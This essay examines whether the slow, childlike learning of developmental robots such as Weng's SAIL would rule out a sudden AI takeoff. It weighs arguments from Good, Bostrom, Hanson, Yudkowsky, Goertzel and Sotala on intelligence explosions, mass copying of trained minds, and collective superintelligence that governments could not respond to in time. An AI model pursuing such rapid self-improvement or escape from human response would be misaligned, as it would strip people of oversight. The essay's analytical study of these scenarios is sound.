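# Does slow, childlike learning rule out a sudden AI takeoff?

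## What it means to raise a machine, and what a sudden takeoff would be

Researchers in developmental robotics build machines that learn as infants do, by moving about, sensing what happens and taking correction from adults. The field took shape around 2000. Its founders argued that nobody can write a general intelligence as a program, and that people will have to raise one over a long stretch of ordinary time. An AI takeoff is the passage from machines of roughly human ability to machines far beyond it. Some writers expect it to take decades, and others expect it to take days. The slow-development argument holds that if a machine's mind needs a childhood, its abilities should grow slowly and visibly, so a sudden takeoff should not happen.

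### The raised machine

The idea of raising a machine goes back at least to the British mathematician Alan Turing and his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". Turing estimated that programming an adult mind by hand might take sixty people fifty years, provided they threw nothing away. He suggested writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. Weng (2003), in *Autonomous Mental Development*, quotes Turing's hope that a child's brain contains so little mechanism that something like it could easily be programmed, and his assumption that educating it would take about as much work as educating a human child. Turing's approach would therefore reduce the work of programming but not of teaching. He was estimating work rather than time, though, and several teachers or a faster pupil might finish in fewer years.

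Half a century later Juyang Weng, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, tried to turn the child machine into a research field. In April 2000 about thirty researchers in neuroscience, developmental psychology, machine intelligence and robotics met at his university for a Workshop on Development and Learning. The US National Science Foundation and the defence research agency DARPA paid for it. That October Weng, James McClelland and five colleagues (2000) asked US agencies for $70 million over five years in *Computational Autonomous Mental Development*. The same seven people made the case to a wider public in *Science* in January 2001.

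In their *Science* article *Autonomous Mental Development by Robots and Animals*, Weng, McClelland and colleagues objected to three existing ways of building an intelligent machine. Some engineers programmed the knowledge for a given task directly into the machine. Others "spoon-fed" a computer sensory data that people had edited beforehand, and ran a learning program made for one task. A third group bred robots by "genetic search", keeping the fittest of each generation, mostly in simulated worlds. Weng and colleagues judged that none of these methods could reach the abilities of an adult brain.

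Their complaint about machine learning was that, before any data arrived, an engineer had already understood the task and chosen a representation for it, meaning the set of quantities the program uses to describe its problem. The programs of the day did learn, but only by adjusting numbers within that representation. If a designer builds a face detector around skin colour, no amount of data will teach it to follow a spoken order.

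They called their proposal autonomous mental development, or AMD. They defined it as a process in which an embodied system, natural or artificial, develops mental capabilities by interacting with its environment in real time through its own sensors and effectors (the parts it acts with, such as arms or wheels). A developmental program controls this process. An animal's program is in its genes, and a robot's is written by a person.

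The developmental procedure for making a robot has four steps. Engineers design a body to suit where the robot will work, such as on land or under water. They write a developmental program, then switch the robot on, which is its "birth". People then raise it by interacting with it in real time over a long period, from "infancy" to "adulthood". The traditional procedure also has four steps, but it starts with a task. An engineer understands the task, designs a representation for it, writes a program using that representation and runs the program.

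Weng later put the difference in symbols. Treat the human developer as a function *H* that takes in some conditions and gives out an agent *A*. In traditional engineering

*A* = *H*(*E*, *T*),

where *E* stands for the conditions in which the agent will operate and *T* for its task. In autonomous development the newborn agent, at time zero, is

*A*(0) = *H*(*E*).

The robot starts with a general program that isn't written for any particular task. Its later abilities come from that program and from what has happened to it since birth. The teacher can't directly change the robot's internal representation, which is closed after birth, but can guide the robot's arm, as one guides a child's hand in writing, or press a "good" or a "bad" button.

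Weng and colleagues set out the contrast in a table. The words in brackets come from their white paper of 2000.

| Property of the program | Traditional | Developmental |
|---|---|---|
| Not specific to one task | No | Yes |
| Tasks unknown when the programmer writes it | No | Yes |
| Generates its own representation of an unknown task | No | Yes |
| Learns online as animals do (from one instance, while performing) | No | Yes |
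| Open-ended learning (of more and more new tasks) | No | Yes |

The white paper's "traditional" column explicitly includes the neural networks of the time. Both kinds of program remain specific to a body's particular cameras and limbs.

The authors' best support for the idea that one general program could do so much was an experiment on ferrets. Sur and two co-workers rerouted the nerves from the eyes of young ferrets into the auditory pathway. The auditory cortex gradually developed a representation normally found in the visual cortex, and the animals learned to perform visual tasks with it. This is good evidence that one learning procedure can serve two senses. It doesn't show how long such learning must take, or whether the ferrets could have learned as well from a recording as from looking around for themselves.

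For those points the authors relied on more general reasoning. They wrote that a robot cannot learn complex skills before the simpler skills these require. For example, it will not learn to write if it has not learned to hold a pen. They also wrote that nobody can collect a robot's experience in advance, because what it senses depends on what it is doing at that moment and on everything it has done before. In the white paper, Weng and colleagues concluded that a neural network that can take in only offline data edited by humans does not develop a mind, even if it learns step by step. That conclusion would apply to pretraining, the first and largest training stage of today's language models, in which a model learns to predict recorded text and other data.

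Their targets were modest. With five years of funding, they expected developmental robots to run continuously for half a year or longer and to reach a mental age of about six months on the Bayley Scales, a clinical test of infant development. They thought even this would be significant because the same program should let a robot reach higher mental ages without being rewritten. Two early robots, Darwin V in San Diego and Weng's SAIL, gave them some hope.

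### The intelligence explosion

The classic argument for a takeoff comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. This would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, restates the idea as a chain in which each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one.

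Good's argument establishes the order of events but not their timing, so it is compatible with both a fast schedule and a slow one. If the first generation of machines takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all the generations together fit into four years, however many there are. If every generation takes twenty years because each new machine has to be taught, a century produces five of them.

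In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) thought that a brain-like machine would be trained much like a baby, first by demonstration with reward and punishment, and later by conversation. He thought the hard part would be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, one could probably build the equivalent of a baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, by which he meant far faster than it ever had. His guess for the date was 1978.

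Good, an early champion of the intelligence explosion, assumed that the machine would have a childhood. He saw no conflict between the two, apparently because he placed the childhood before the explosion. He may also have expected the childhood to be short, since in his 1965 paper he wanted the machine to handle ordinary language well so that its instructor could teach it rapidly and it could later teach the instructor rapidly.

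Good also allowed for a machine that would not design its own replacement but would improve itself bit by bit, by acquiring new equipment. Later writers made this kind of self-improvement central to their accounts of an intelligence explosion. They described a "seed AI", a program that understands its own code well enough to rewrite it, and whose rewritten version is better at rewriting. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, treats the explosion as a process of reinvestment, in which intelligence is used to produce more intelligence and the growth rate depends on the returns.

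The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the usual definitions of takeoff speed in his book *Superintelligence*, measuring from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, he calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. During the takeoff, the AI reaches what Bostrom calls the crossover, which *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading guide to the book, explains as the point where most of the inputs to further growth come from the AI itself. A takeoff of six weeks would fall between Bostrom's fast and moderate classes, and few governments could respond to it in time. It therefore makes sense to call a takeoff sudden, or fast, if it takes days to months.

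Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, instead defined a slow takeoff as one in which world economic output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. AI Impacts also quotes this definition. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, far above anything on record for the world as a whole. A takeoff that is slow by Christiano's definition could easily be moderate by Bostrom's.

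Economic output is also a late indicator of AI progress. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, an online forum post, describes an economy in which AI makes up a small share but grows faster than the rest. AI may then improve steadily for years while barely affecting total output, so the economic figures would jump only when AI is about to transform everything.

The word "slow" is also confusing because people use it for both gradual progress and lengthy progress. The essay *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* points out that if AI improves gradually, it is more capable at every date before the breakthrough than it would be if progress depended on one key insight. Tom Davidson, whose forecasting model the essay discusses, therefore measures takeoff by how long it takes to get from AI that can automate 20% of jobs to AI at the human level. He starts measuring well before Bostrom does. The forum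 post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* recommends speaking of long and short duration between levels of capability, and allows that progress can be perfectly smooth and still be over quickly. This is a problem for the slow-development argument, which expects a childhood to be both long and visible, because a machine might pass through every stage in order, with people watching, in two weeks.

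### Arrival, copying and improvement

Three events in the history of a machine mind can be sudden, and a need for slow upbringing affects each one differently.

The arrival of the first capable system is sudden if nothing shortly before it could do nearly as much. Raising a machine makes this unlikely, since a robot would reach a mental age of four shortly before it reached five. Weng and colleagues planned to publish a performance record at the end of each month after birth. But one can also expect a gradual arrival without believing in machine childhoods. A participant in the online discussion of *Superintelligence 6* asked why a human-level AI that reads very fast would not already have read most of the internet while it was still fairly stupid. If it had, it would have little unread knowledge left from which to make a sudden gain in ability.

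A trained program can be copied, whereas every human child has to start from the beginning, whatever its parents know. The developmental roboticists' white paper proposed downloading the "brain" of robots of various mental ages for use on "millions of other computers". The first robot might take twenty years to raise, but the next million would take only as long as transferring the files and finding the hardware. Good saw another advantage in machines that communicate directly, because they could act as a single machine, while human committees have to rely on speech, which is slow.

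In Good's intelligence explosion, machines design better machines, and the speed of this process depends heavily on what each new machine inherits. If a new design has to start again as an infant, every generation must go through its own childhood. Another participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* argued that a redesigned AI would not be fully capable in an instant, since humans need 16 years to develop their full fluid intelligence and perhaps twenty more to become a chief hardware architect. But if the machine can add memory or faster processors to a mind that has already grown up, it does not have to repeat that development.

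Both cases require distinguishing wall-clock time, which is time as it passes in the world, from accumulated experience, which is the amount a system has taken in and learned from. A child gains an hour of experience per hour, and the term "real-time" in the definition of AMD holds a single robot to the same rate. A thousand robots that pooled everything they learned would gather almost three years of experience in a day. Faster electronics would not do the same for one robot in a room. Good supposed that future components would work about a million times as fast as a neuron. At that speed, a year of thinking would take half a minute, but a dropped cup would still take as long to reach the floor. Bostrom's time ranges all refer to wall-clock time, so a mind's need for twenty years of experience would rule out a quick arrival only if nobody could fit that experience into less wall-clock time.

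## The argument from slow development, and the first replies to it

Twenty years of experience would fit into less than twenty years if people could record it beforehand or speed it up. Developmental roboticists gave reasons to doubt that they could. Put together, these reasons make an argument with four premises:

1. *Learning.* A general intelligence has to acquire its abilities from experience. Nobody can program them in.
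2. *Order.* It can learn complex skills only after simpler ones, so its learning has to go through a sequence.
3. *Interaction.* The experience has to come from the learner's own actions. Nobody can record it in advance.
4. *Pace.* Interaction of this kind runs at the speed of the physical and social world.

The conclusion is that a machine can become generally intelligent only through a long upbringing that people can watch, so there will be no sudden takeoff.

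All four premises have a basis in the white paper that Weng and colleagues sent to US funding agencies in October 2000, but the conclusion does not. The white paper discusses household robots, jobs and medicine, but not machines that surpass their makers, and no statement by Weng on takeoff from before 2020 has been found. The slow-development argument is therefore an inference from his premises, which other people came close to drawing.

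### Four premises in one white paper

Weng and colleagues defended the learning premise by arguing that the rules by which a brain learns from its signals could be much simpler than the world those signals come from. An adult mind is extremely complex because it has developed through long contact with that complex world. They compared this to a program that looks up words in its memory, which is easier to model than how all the meanings in Merriam-Webster's dictionary relate to one another. Similarly, an engineer programming where a driver should look has to find rules for every kind of street, and those rules will be useless for any other job.

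They also cited evidence from adult monkeys. Experimenters ran a bar across several of a monkey's fingers and delivered synchronised pulses through it for several days. Neurons that had responded to touch on only one finger came to respond to several. Experience can evidently change how the brain maps the hand, even in an adult, which supports the learning premise, at least for touch. But the change took days rather than years, and we can't estimate from a single change in the sense of touch how long a whole mind takes to form.

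The order premise appears in the white paper under the word "recursive", meaning that later mental development relies on abilities that developed earlier. Talking about technology, for instance, draws on many skills the speaker acquired long before. This premise is plausible, but it is about the order in which abilities develop, not how long they take to develop.

The word "active" corresponds to the interaction premise. A learner changes its surroundings and perceives the result, and different actions lead to different experiences. For example, a student in Alexander Stoytchev's laboratory at Iowa State University wanted a robot to find out for itself which everyday objects are containers. According to the university's article *'The robots are coming'* (2009), the robot could put a ball in a bucket, push the bucket across a table and see whether the ball came along. Nobody could have collected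 exactly that experience beforehand, because nobody knew what the robot would push.

It does not follow from this that recordings cannot teach a machine. If different actions lead to different experiences, two robots will have different histories, but one may still be able to learn from the other's. A robot that watched a thousand films of balls and buckets might work out what a container is as well as one that pushed the buckets itself. Only an experiment can settle this, and the white paper cites none that compared watching with acting.

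Weng and colleagues argued least for the pace premise. They asked for "real-time" interaction throughout, but they treated real time as a speed the robot had to reach. One of their reasons for starting in 2000 was that an ordinary PC workstation had become fast enough to simulate the development of vision on a robot in real time. Their concern was that the computer might not keep up with the world. The slow-development argument depends on the opposite claim, that the world's pace would hold the computer back, which other writers made more directly.

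### Those who came close to the conclusion

Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, criticised what he called "thinkism", the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems by thought alone. Experiments on cells and bodies take as long as the biological processes they study. A useful AI would therefore have to act in the world, and Kelly expected physical processes to often limit its speed. He was writing about scientific discovery rather than childhood learning.

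In *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk against Bostrom's book of the same name, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski argued that the first AI would have to develop on a human timescale, because events in the real world take seconds or longer to observe and it would have only people to learn from. He also noted that more intelligent animals tend to have longer childhoods. He allowed that a machine might develop faster, though he did not know by how much, and joked that people would be looking after it for decades before it could enslave anyone. But the comparison with animals is weak evidence about machines, because every animal has to start again from birth and all animals have neurons of roughly the same speed.

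Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot and then turned to theories of the brain, said the singularity "will never happen", according to *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, an online collection of objections and replies. He defined the singularity as intelligent machines designing other machines and becoming extremely intelligent in a short time. He argued that intelligence consists largely of experience and training, rather than brain size or algorithms, and that machines would have to train in each field of expertise, which takes time.

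Hawkins's version uses the learning and pace premises but not the interaction premise. This makes it easier to defend, because he doesn't have to show that recordings are useless. But if a machine can train on recordings, how long it trains depends on how fast it can process them, and Hawkins needs a further reason why that processing should be slow.

The best-known line on the subject comes from Ted Chiang's story "The Lifecycle of Software Objects", in which people raise digital beings from birth to adolescence. Ana, one of the caretakers, reflects that if you want the common sense that comes from twenty years in the world, you have to spend twenty years on it, because "experience is algorithmically incompressible". The philosopher Catherine Stinson uses the line against the idea of a runaway superintelligence. In *Raising an AI Teenager*, she argues that a general intelligence would need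 several senses and the ability to act both physically and socially. She also doubts the later steps of an intelligence explosion, because each new AI would need better social and practical skills as well as better programming skills.

Ana's phrase draws on information theory, in which data are incompressible if no program shorter than the data can reproduce them. This limits how short a description of the data can be, not how quickly the data can be copied or read. A file of random digits is incompressible, but a computer can copy it in a moment and read it far faster than a person could have produced it by rolling dice. Ana may be right that no short summary can replace twenty years of experience, but a machine might still take in the full record in an afternoon.

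The developmental roboticists themselves mostly did not conclude that slow learning rules out a sudden takeoff. Stoytchev said in *'The robots are coming'* that "It takes a really long time to develop skills", but he was talking about humans, and in the same article he expected personal robots "very soon". Robohub's *why robots will not be smarter than humans by 2029* points out that "an awful lot happens between birth and adulthood". That is an objection to an early date for human-level AI and doesn't address what happens afterwards.

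Ben Goertzel, who works on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, raised a different objection. In an online comment, he wrote that the first human-level AGIs would not be smart enough to massively increase their own intelligence by modifying themselves. He said he had never heard a convincing argument that a "toddler-level" AGI had a meaningful chance of doing so. His critics replied that a machine at the level of a toddler by one measure might be far above human adults by another, such as working with computer code. Goertzel's remark is convincing if a machine's abilities mature together, as a child's roughly do. The order premise doesn't guarantee that they will, since it requires only that each skill come after the simpler skills it depends on.

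### Copying a grown mind

Weng and colleagues expected people to raise machines and then copy them. They thought that for the first ten to twenty years, developmental robots would go mainly to research institutions, amusement parks, public services and the defence industry, while consumers would use software downloaded from these robots.

Suppose people raise one robot for twenty years and it becomes a competent engineer. A day later, a million computers are running copies of it. In the first 24 hours the copies do a million days of work, which is more than 2,700 years. This example satisfies every premise of the argument, because the robot learned its skills from experience, in order, through its own actions and at the world's pace. Yet the number of robot engineers has grown from one to a million overnight. Even Ana, in Chiang's story, accepts that someone could take a snapshot of a raised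 being and copy it without limit.

Hardware would limit the copying. According to Weng and colleagues, enough disk space to match a human brain cost about $250,000 in June 2000, so the disks for a million copies would have cost $250 billion. The copies would also know only what the original knew. They could divide a large project among themselves, but they might all fail at a problem the original could not understand. Whether this would amount to a takeoff depends on what "far beyond human" means. Bostrom counts a "collective superintelligence", in which many smaller intellects together outperform any existing system. A million coordinated engineers might qualify even if none were cleverer than the first.

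*Criticisms of intelligence explosion* goes further in its reply to Hawkins. It describes a superintelligent machine spread across the internet, which gains experience through billions of sub-agents at once and shares what each one learns almost instantly. In the engineer example, people copy the machine after its upbringing, whereas pooling experience in this way would shorten the learning itself. Because the machine is already superintelligent, the reply concerns later growth rather than the first upbringing, but the four premises don't rule out trying the same thing with infant machines.

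A little arithmetic makes this clear. Let *E* be the years of experience that an upbringing requires, *n* the number of bodies that learn at once and pool everything without loss, and *s* the speed of their interaction compared with ordinary life. The upbringing then takes

*T* = *E* / (*n* × *s*)

years. The pace premise sets *s* at 1, but no premise sets *n* at 1. With *E* at twenty years and a thousand robots, *T* is about a week. This is an ideal case. It assumes that one mind can absorb lessons from a thousand different bodies, that these bodies don't all learn the same thing, and that no stage has a minimum length. The order premise matters here, because robots cannot practise the second stage while they are still learning the first. They can only share the work within each stage.

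### The explosion after the upbringing

A slow upbringing also matters less if the takeoff begins only after the upbringing ends. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore and Goertzel 2011) excludes the period of building and training from the intelligence explosion, which it says starts when a sufficiently well-qualified AGI begins work at an AGI research laboratory. A machine that could only do housework would not start one. Goertzel could therefore dismiss the idea of a self-improving toddler and still believe in the explosion. A twenty-year upbringing would delay the explosion by twenty years, but would not by itself determine how fast it then went.

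Loosemore and Goertzel wanted to show that machines would probably rise from human level to a hundred or a thousand times that level. They illustrated the upper figure with an AGI that goes from school physics to the theory of relativity in a day. They were less committed on timing. Intelligence might take two months to double for the first time if the AGI ran on ordinary hardware, or five years if it needed an expensive supercomputer whose owners moved slowly. They would even call a century-long climb an explosion of sorts. One can therefore accept much of their case without expecting a sudden takeoff.

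Loosemore and Goertzel's essay responds to a list of possible limits on the speed of self-improvement, which the futurist Anders Sandberg posted to an email discussion group in January 2011. Sandberg had noticed how confident people were about that speed, some expecting it to be fast and others slow, and asked which factor would limit it most. He suggested seven, and the essay discusses the first two together.

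| Sandberg's limiting factor | Loosemore and Goertzel's answer |
|---|---|
| Economic growth rate; availability of investment | A working prototype would attract national funding on the scale of the Apollo project |
| Gathering empirical information | More intelligent researchers will find faster ways to do experiments |
| Software complexity | An AGI can leave its software alone and move to faster hardware |
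| Hardware demands | If the first AGI needs a supercomputer, copying starts slowly and accelerates as hardware gets cheaper |
| Bandwidth | Copies can divide research into parts that need little communication |
| Lightspeed lags | Neurons are so slow that electronics could run a thousand times faster before distance became a problem |

The factor closest to the slow-development argument is the gathering of empirical information, which Sandberg described as experimenting and interacting with an environment. It applies the pace premise to the machine's working life as well as its childhood. Loosemore and Goertzel accepted that it might be impossible to split some experiments into shorter ones run in parallel, just as nine women cannot produce a baby in one month. But they thought that how long an experiment takes often depends on the experimenter's intelligence. A more intelligent experimenter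 might not have to wait for a silicon crystal to grow, for example, because they might find a tiny experiment that gives the same information sooner.

They also argued that it would be a surprising coincidence if research laboratories, which are short of good scientists, had also reached the limit of how fast anyone can do experiments. Companies complain about the cost of staff rather than how slowly natural processes run. If the world had twice as many scientists, some of the extra ones would surely find quicker methods, so the limit must lie beyond present practice.

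This is a good argument that experiments can get faster, but not that they can get a thousand times faster. Consider a project in which researchers spend 90% of the time thinking and 10% waiting for results. If they think a thousand times faster but wait as long as before, the project goes only about ten times faster, because waiting now takes up nearly all the time. To speed up the whole project a thousandfold, they have to cut the waiting by a factor of a thousand too. Relativity suits the argument better than a new drug would, because Einstein could work largely from results that other physicists had already published.

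Loosemore and Goertzel conceded part of this. They wrote that nobody can fully understand the limits on experiments ahead of time, and that the factors interact in ways too complex for firm conclusions. They claimed that a thousand years of science might arrive in one year, provided that the speed of physical experiments does not become a significant factor. Anyone who accepts the pace premise would dispute that condition.

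They preferred to increase intelligence through faster hardware, which would let a grown mind keep what it had learned. They believed that better mechanisms of thinking, or "depth of thought", would be harder to achieve and might be subject to limits that nobody yet understands. A mind with new mechanisms might also be unable to use the old mind's memories and skills, in which case it would need a new upbringing.

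### Reading the library

Bostrom pointed out another shortcut, which he called a "content overhang". People have written down an enormous amount of what they know, but a machine gains little from this material until it can understand it. It could then absorb a library as fast as its processors allow, and so learn what millions of people learned without repeating their experiences.

The white paper allows for learning by reading. One of its research problems is "communicative learning", by which Weng and colleagues meant learning through language, including written language, as children do in class. They expected their robots to screen emails and browse documents. In that case, the interaction premise applies most strongly to the years before a machine can read. Suppose a robot learns to read well at the age of six and has fourteen years of education left. A person reading one book a day would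 finish about 5,100 books in that time, but a machine that took one second per book would finish them in less than an hour and a half.

Reading is a poor way to acquire some skills. A robot could study every book about swimming and still sink, because the books don't describe how its own joints and sensors will behave in water. A content overhang is most useful for knowledge that people have put into words. It also produces a jump only if the AI gains understanding late and all at once.

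### Practice, feedback and simulation

People rarely become experts from books alone, and psychologists have studied how much practice they need and what kind. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, uses this research to ask how quickly a machine could surpass human experts. He takes expertise to consist of mental representations that let a person recognise a situation and know what to do.

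One of Sotala's examples is a fire lieutenant who took his crew into a house to put out a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the room was too hot and too quiet for a fire of that size. The lieutenant ordered everyone out without knowing why, and the floor then collapsed into a burning basement. He had learned through practice what a normal kitchen fire was like. Sotala accepts the learning premise to the extent that he thinks a machine would also have to learn such regularities, since it cannot calculate every possibility by brute force.

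Practice works only with feedback. Weather forecasters repeat the same task and soon find out whether they were right, while intelligence analysts face a new problem each time and may never find out. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had disagreed about how far to trust experts, came to agree that skilled intuition requires a predictable subject, prolonged practice and rapid, clear feedback. Sotala also reports a meta-analysis which found that practice contributes more to performance in more predictable activities.

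This research argues that the pace premise applies more strongly to some subjects than to others. A machine can find out within seconds whether a program runs, but it has to wait five years to check a five-year forecast. The pace of the world therefore barely limits how fast it can learn to program, but severely limits how fast it can learn long-range politics. A machine learning both could become an excellent programmer long before it became competent at politics.

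Experts also use mental simulation. They imagine how a situation came about and what would follow from each action, which lets them try things they have never done. As evidence of how far this can go, Sotala cites the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest whose best participants, called superforecasters, beat professional intelligence analysts with access to classified data. Most of the questions lay outside the superforecasters' own fields. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5, their error was 0.25 after the first year, compared with 0.37 for the other participants. It fell to 0.07 by the end of the second year. They also predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days ahead.

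In the equation above, better reasoning reduces *E*, the amount of experience a learner needs, by getting more out of each piece of information. But the superforecasters were adults with decades of experience, and Sotala says that good simulation depends on accurate representations, which come from practice. His evidence therefore suggests that a mind with a solid basis of experience could reason well beyond it, but gives little reason to think that a machine with almost no experience could use simulation in place of a childhood.

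In 2016 Sotala concluded that an AI might plausibly become a major or even dominant actor within days or weeks, because he found no meaningful lower bound on the time required. In the revised abstract he no longer mentions days or weeks and claims only that AI could substantially improve on human intelligence, though he still holds in the text that rapid development cannot be ruled out. The revised wording fits his evidence better, because not knowing the minimum time leaves a short one possible but gives no particular reason to expect it.

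### Content and architecture

How much a long upbringing matters depends on where a mind's ability comes from. The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on a blog in 2008, in an exchange that they and colleagues later published as a book. They distinguished a mind's content, the knowledge and skills it has accumulated, from its architecture, the general design by which it learns and reasons.

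Hanson thought that content accounted for most of a mind's ability. In a passage that *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* quotes, he compares a mind to a city. Both have a vast number of parts that depend on one another, and he argues that both improve best gradually because nobody knows enough to redesign the whole at once. If he is right, a team with a clever new architecture still has to fill it with content, and other teams can catch up while it does.

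Yudkowsky gave more weight to architecture. Human and chimpanzee brains are similar in most respects, and evolution produced the differences quickly by its own standards, yet only humans have built cities and rockets. Upbringing cannot make up the difference, since apes trained intensively by humans still don't reach human abilities. A modest improvement in a machine's design might have an equally large effect.

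A critic in *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* replies that the chimpanzee was a special case. Its brain was highly developed and lacked only the ability to use symbols, so adding that ability made everything else more valuable. Computers have always been good with symbols, so they have no such gap. The collection's response is that computers may have a different gap, because people are building up enormous computing power without yet knowing the algorithms for general intelligence. One missing idea could then put all that power to use.

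The chimpanzee example also partly supports Hanson. A human child has the better architecture from birth but still takes about twenty years to become an engineer, and a child who grew up without language or teachers would never build a rocket. Architecture seems to determine how much a mind can gain from its experience, but the mind still needs that experience.

Even if content matters most, growth could be fast once the content exists in a form people can copy. Hanson himself expected rapid economic growth from brain emulations, which are computer models of particular human brains. An emulation of an adult engineer would start with what the engineer had learned since childhood, so nobody would have to raise it.

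### If every premise held

The argument depends more on the interaction premise than on the others. If that premise fails, a machine may still have to learn everything, and in the right order, but it can learn from recordings at the speed of its processors. The pace of the world then no longer matters, because the recorded events have already happened. If the pace premise fails, for instance because a simulation that runs faster than the real world is good enough, the machine can learn from its own actions and still develop quickly.

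Suppose that all four premises hold and that robots cannot pool what they learn. Then no machine could jump from infancy to adulthood, and the first one with human abilities could not appear until its upbringing was complete. If the upbringing took twenty years, anyone able to observe it would have close to twenty years' notice, though outsiders would have that notice only if the project was public. A laboratory that started ten years behind could not overtake the leader simply by buying more computers, although it could steal a copy of the leader's machine.

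The four premises do not by themselves imply that the takeoff after that upbringing would be slow. That conclusion requires two further claims, neither of which Weng and colleagues made. The first is that each substantially better mind would have to go through its own long upbringing instead of inheriting what an earlier one had learned. The second is that large numbers of copies working together would not count as a system far beyond human ability. Without these claims, twenty years of slow, visible development could end with a million adult machines starting work in the same week.

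## Robots that were raised in real time

No robot has come near the adulthood that the slow-development argument assumes. The ones that researchers raised around 2000 learned to follow a corridor, point an arm at a toy and obey short spoken commands. But their makers tried to meet Weng's conditions by giving a machine a body and a general learning program, and then teaching it in person.

The most fully documented of these robots is SAIL (Self-organizing, Autonomous, Incremental Learner), which Weng's group at Michigan State began building in the mid-1990s. SAIL was about the size of a person and rolled on a base adapted from a wheelchair. It had two cameras, an arm with six joints, and touch sensors through which people could guide its movements. Its computer was a fast PC for 1998, with 512 megabytes of memory.

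### One learning cycle

SAIL went through the same cycle about ten times a second. In *From Neural Networks to the Brain*, Weng and Hwang explain how it worked as the robot learned to move through a building.

The cycle starts with a tiny picture, 30 by 40 pixels, from each of the two cameras. The program keeps three moments' worth of pictures as some record of what has just happened, which makes 2 × 1,200 × 3 = 7,200 numbers. It also takes in what the wheels are doing, because the view just before a turn can look almost the same as the view just after it has begun.

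Next, the program searches its memory for a similar situation. The memory is a tree that the program builds itself, using a method called incremental hierarchical discriminant regression, or IHDR. The tree starts with all the robot's past views in one group and divides them into smaller groups at each branching. The program chooses the group closest to the current view at each branching until it reaches a "leaf" that holds a few stored examples. It then picks the best match and looks up the action that went with it.

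The program decides how to divide the views by first grouping past experiences according to the action they called for, such as steering ten degrees to the left. It then works out which features of the images best separate those groups. A poster on the wall doesn't help predict the steering, so the program learns to ignore it. Engineers don't have to specify that posters are irrelevant or that corners exist.

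If a teacher pushes the robot, the program stores the push as the correct action for the current view. It adds a new example only if the view is different enough from the stored ones. Otherwise it averages the view into an old example. It also deletes parts of the tree as memory fills up, which is a kind of forgetting. If nobody is pushing, the robot carries out the action the search found.

The teacher can then press the "good" or the "bad" button. The robot may store several possible actions for one view, each with an estimated value. Pressing a button changes the values of the action the robot has just taken and the last few steps that led to it. The next time the robot sees a similar view, it takes the action with the highest value. Weng's group also worked out a value system in which punishment counted most, then reward, then novelty. An event was novel if the program had failed to predict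 it, so the robot could respond to new things even when nobody was pressing buttons.

All this had to finish within a tenth of a second, however much the robot had learned. A tree makes this possible because the number of branchings on the way down grows only with the logarithm of the memory's size. SAIL ran at ten cycles a second with a memory of about 10⁷ bytes. Weng and Hwang put the capacity of an adult human brain at 10¹⁴ bytes, and estimated that a memory of that size would need a computer faster by a factor of

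log(10¹⁴) / log(10⁷) = 14 / 7 = 2.

They admitted that this was "not very realistic", partly because extra senses would add to the work. The estimate also covers only the time it takes to find a memory, not how useful the memory is.

### What SAIL learned

SAIL's first lessons were trips around the second floor of the university's Engineering Building. The teacher steered by pressing sensors on the robot's shoulders, and let go when it was doing well. One trip was usually enough for a straight stretch of corridor, while a corner took about ten. After ten laps SAIL could go round by itself, apart from occasional mistakes at five places with very large windows, because its cameras had a fixed exposure and could not adjust to the light. An earlier robot from the same laboratory, whose camera adjusted automatically, made no mistakes there.

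The robot's training was much shorter than a childhood. It lasted ten laps, and one recorded lap contained 3,533 pairs of images. If the robot took ten pairs a second, a lap lasted about six minutes and the whole training about an hour.

Weng and Hwang also used that recording to measure how well the robot steered. In simulation, they trained the learning program on the images and their correct headings, then tested it on another 3,386 pairs. The program did reasonably well after one pass through the recording and improved over 16 passes. This counts against the interaction premise, at least for corridors, because the program learned from stored images while the robot stood still. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a robot that drifts off course will see views that a recording of good driving doesn't contain. But even in the live lessons, a person did much of the steering. The engineers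 had also used offline learning before SAIL's "birth" to give it a built-in tendency to look at moving objects, because this was faster and more reliable than programming that tendency by hand.

SAIL learned to reach for objects in a laboratory. The teacher held up an object, used the touch sensors to turn the robot's eyes towards it, and brought the arm forward once the object was in the centre of view. The arm turned with the eyes, so a robot that had learned to look at the object was already aiming its arm at it. In tests on recorded lessons, the program reliably centred the object after three passes. Weng and Hwang pointed out that the robot has an advantage in speed because nobody can pull a baby's eyes into position. A machine can therefore learn more than a child in an hour of real time, because engineers can design its body for teaching.

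Spoken commands worked similarly. In *Developmental Robots*, Weng and Zhang describe a trainer who said a command and then pressed the sensor that produced the right movement. After 15 to 30 minutes with one trainer, SAIL obeyed about 90% of the time. They list fifteen commands, with success rates from 80% for "hand close" to 100% for "arm up" and all four eye commands. They gave each arm and eye command only ten times, so the differences among those commands don't mean much.

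Once SAIL knew some commands, its teachers could use them in later lessons. Instead of pushing the robot round a corner, they could tell it to turn left. They also taught it to combine movements by giving a new command followed by two familiar ones. SAIL made the two familiar movements, and in time it made both on hearing the new command alone. These lessons illustrate the order premise because they relied on what the robot had already learned.

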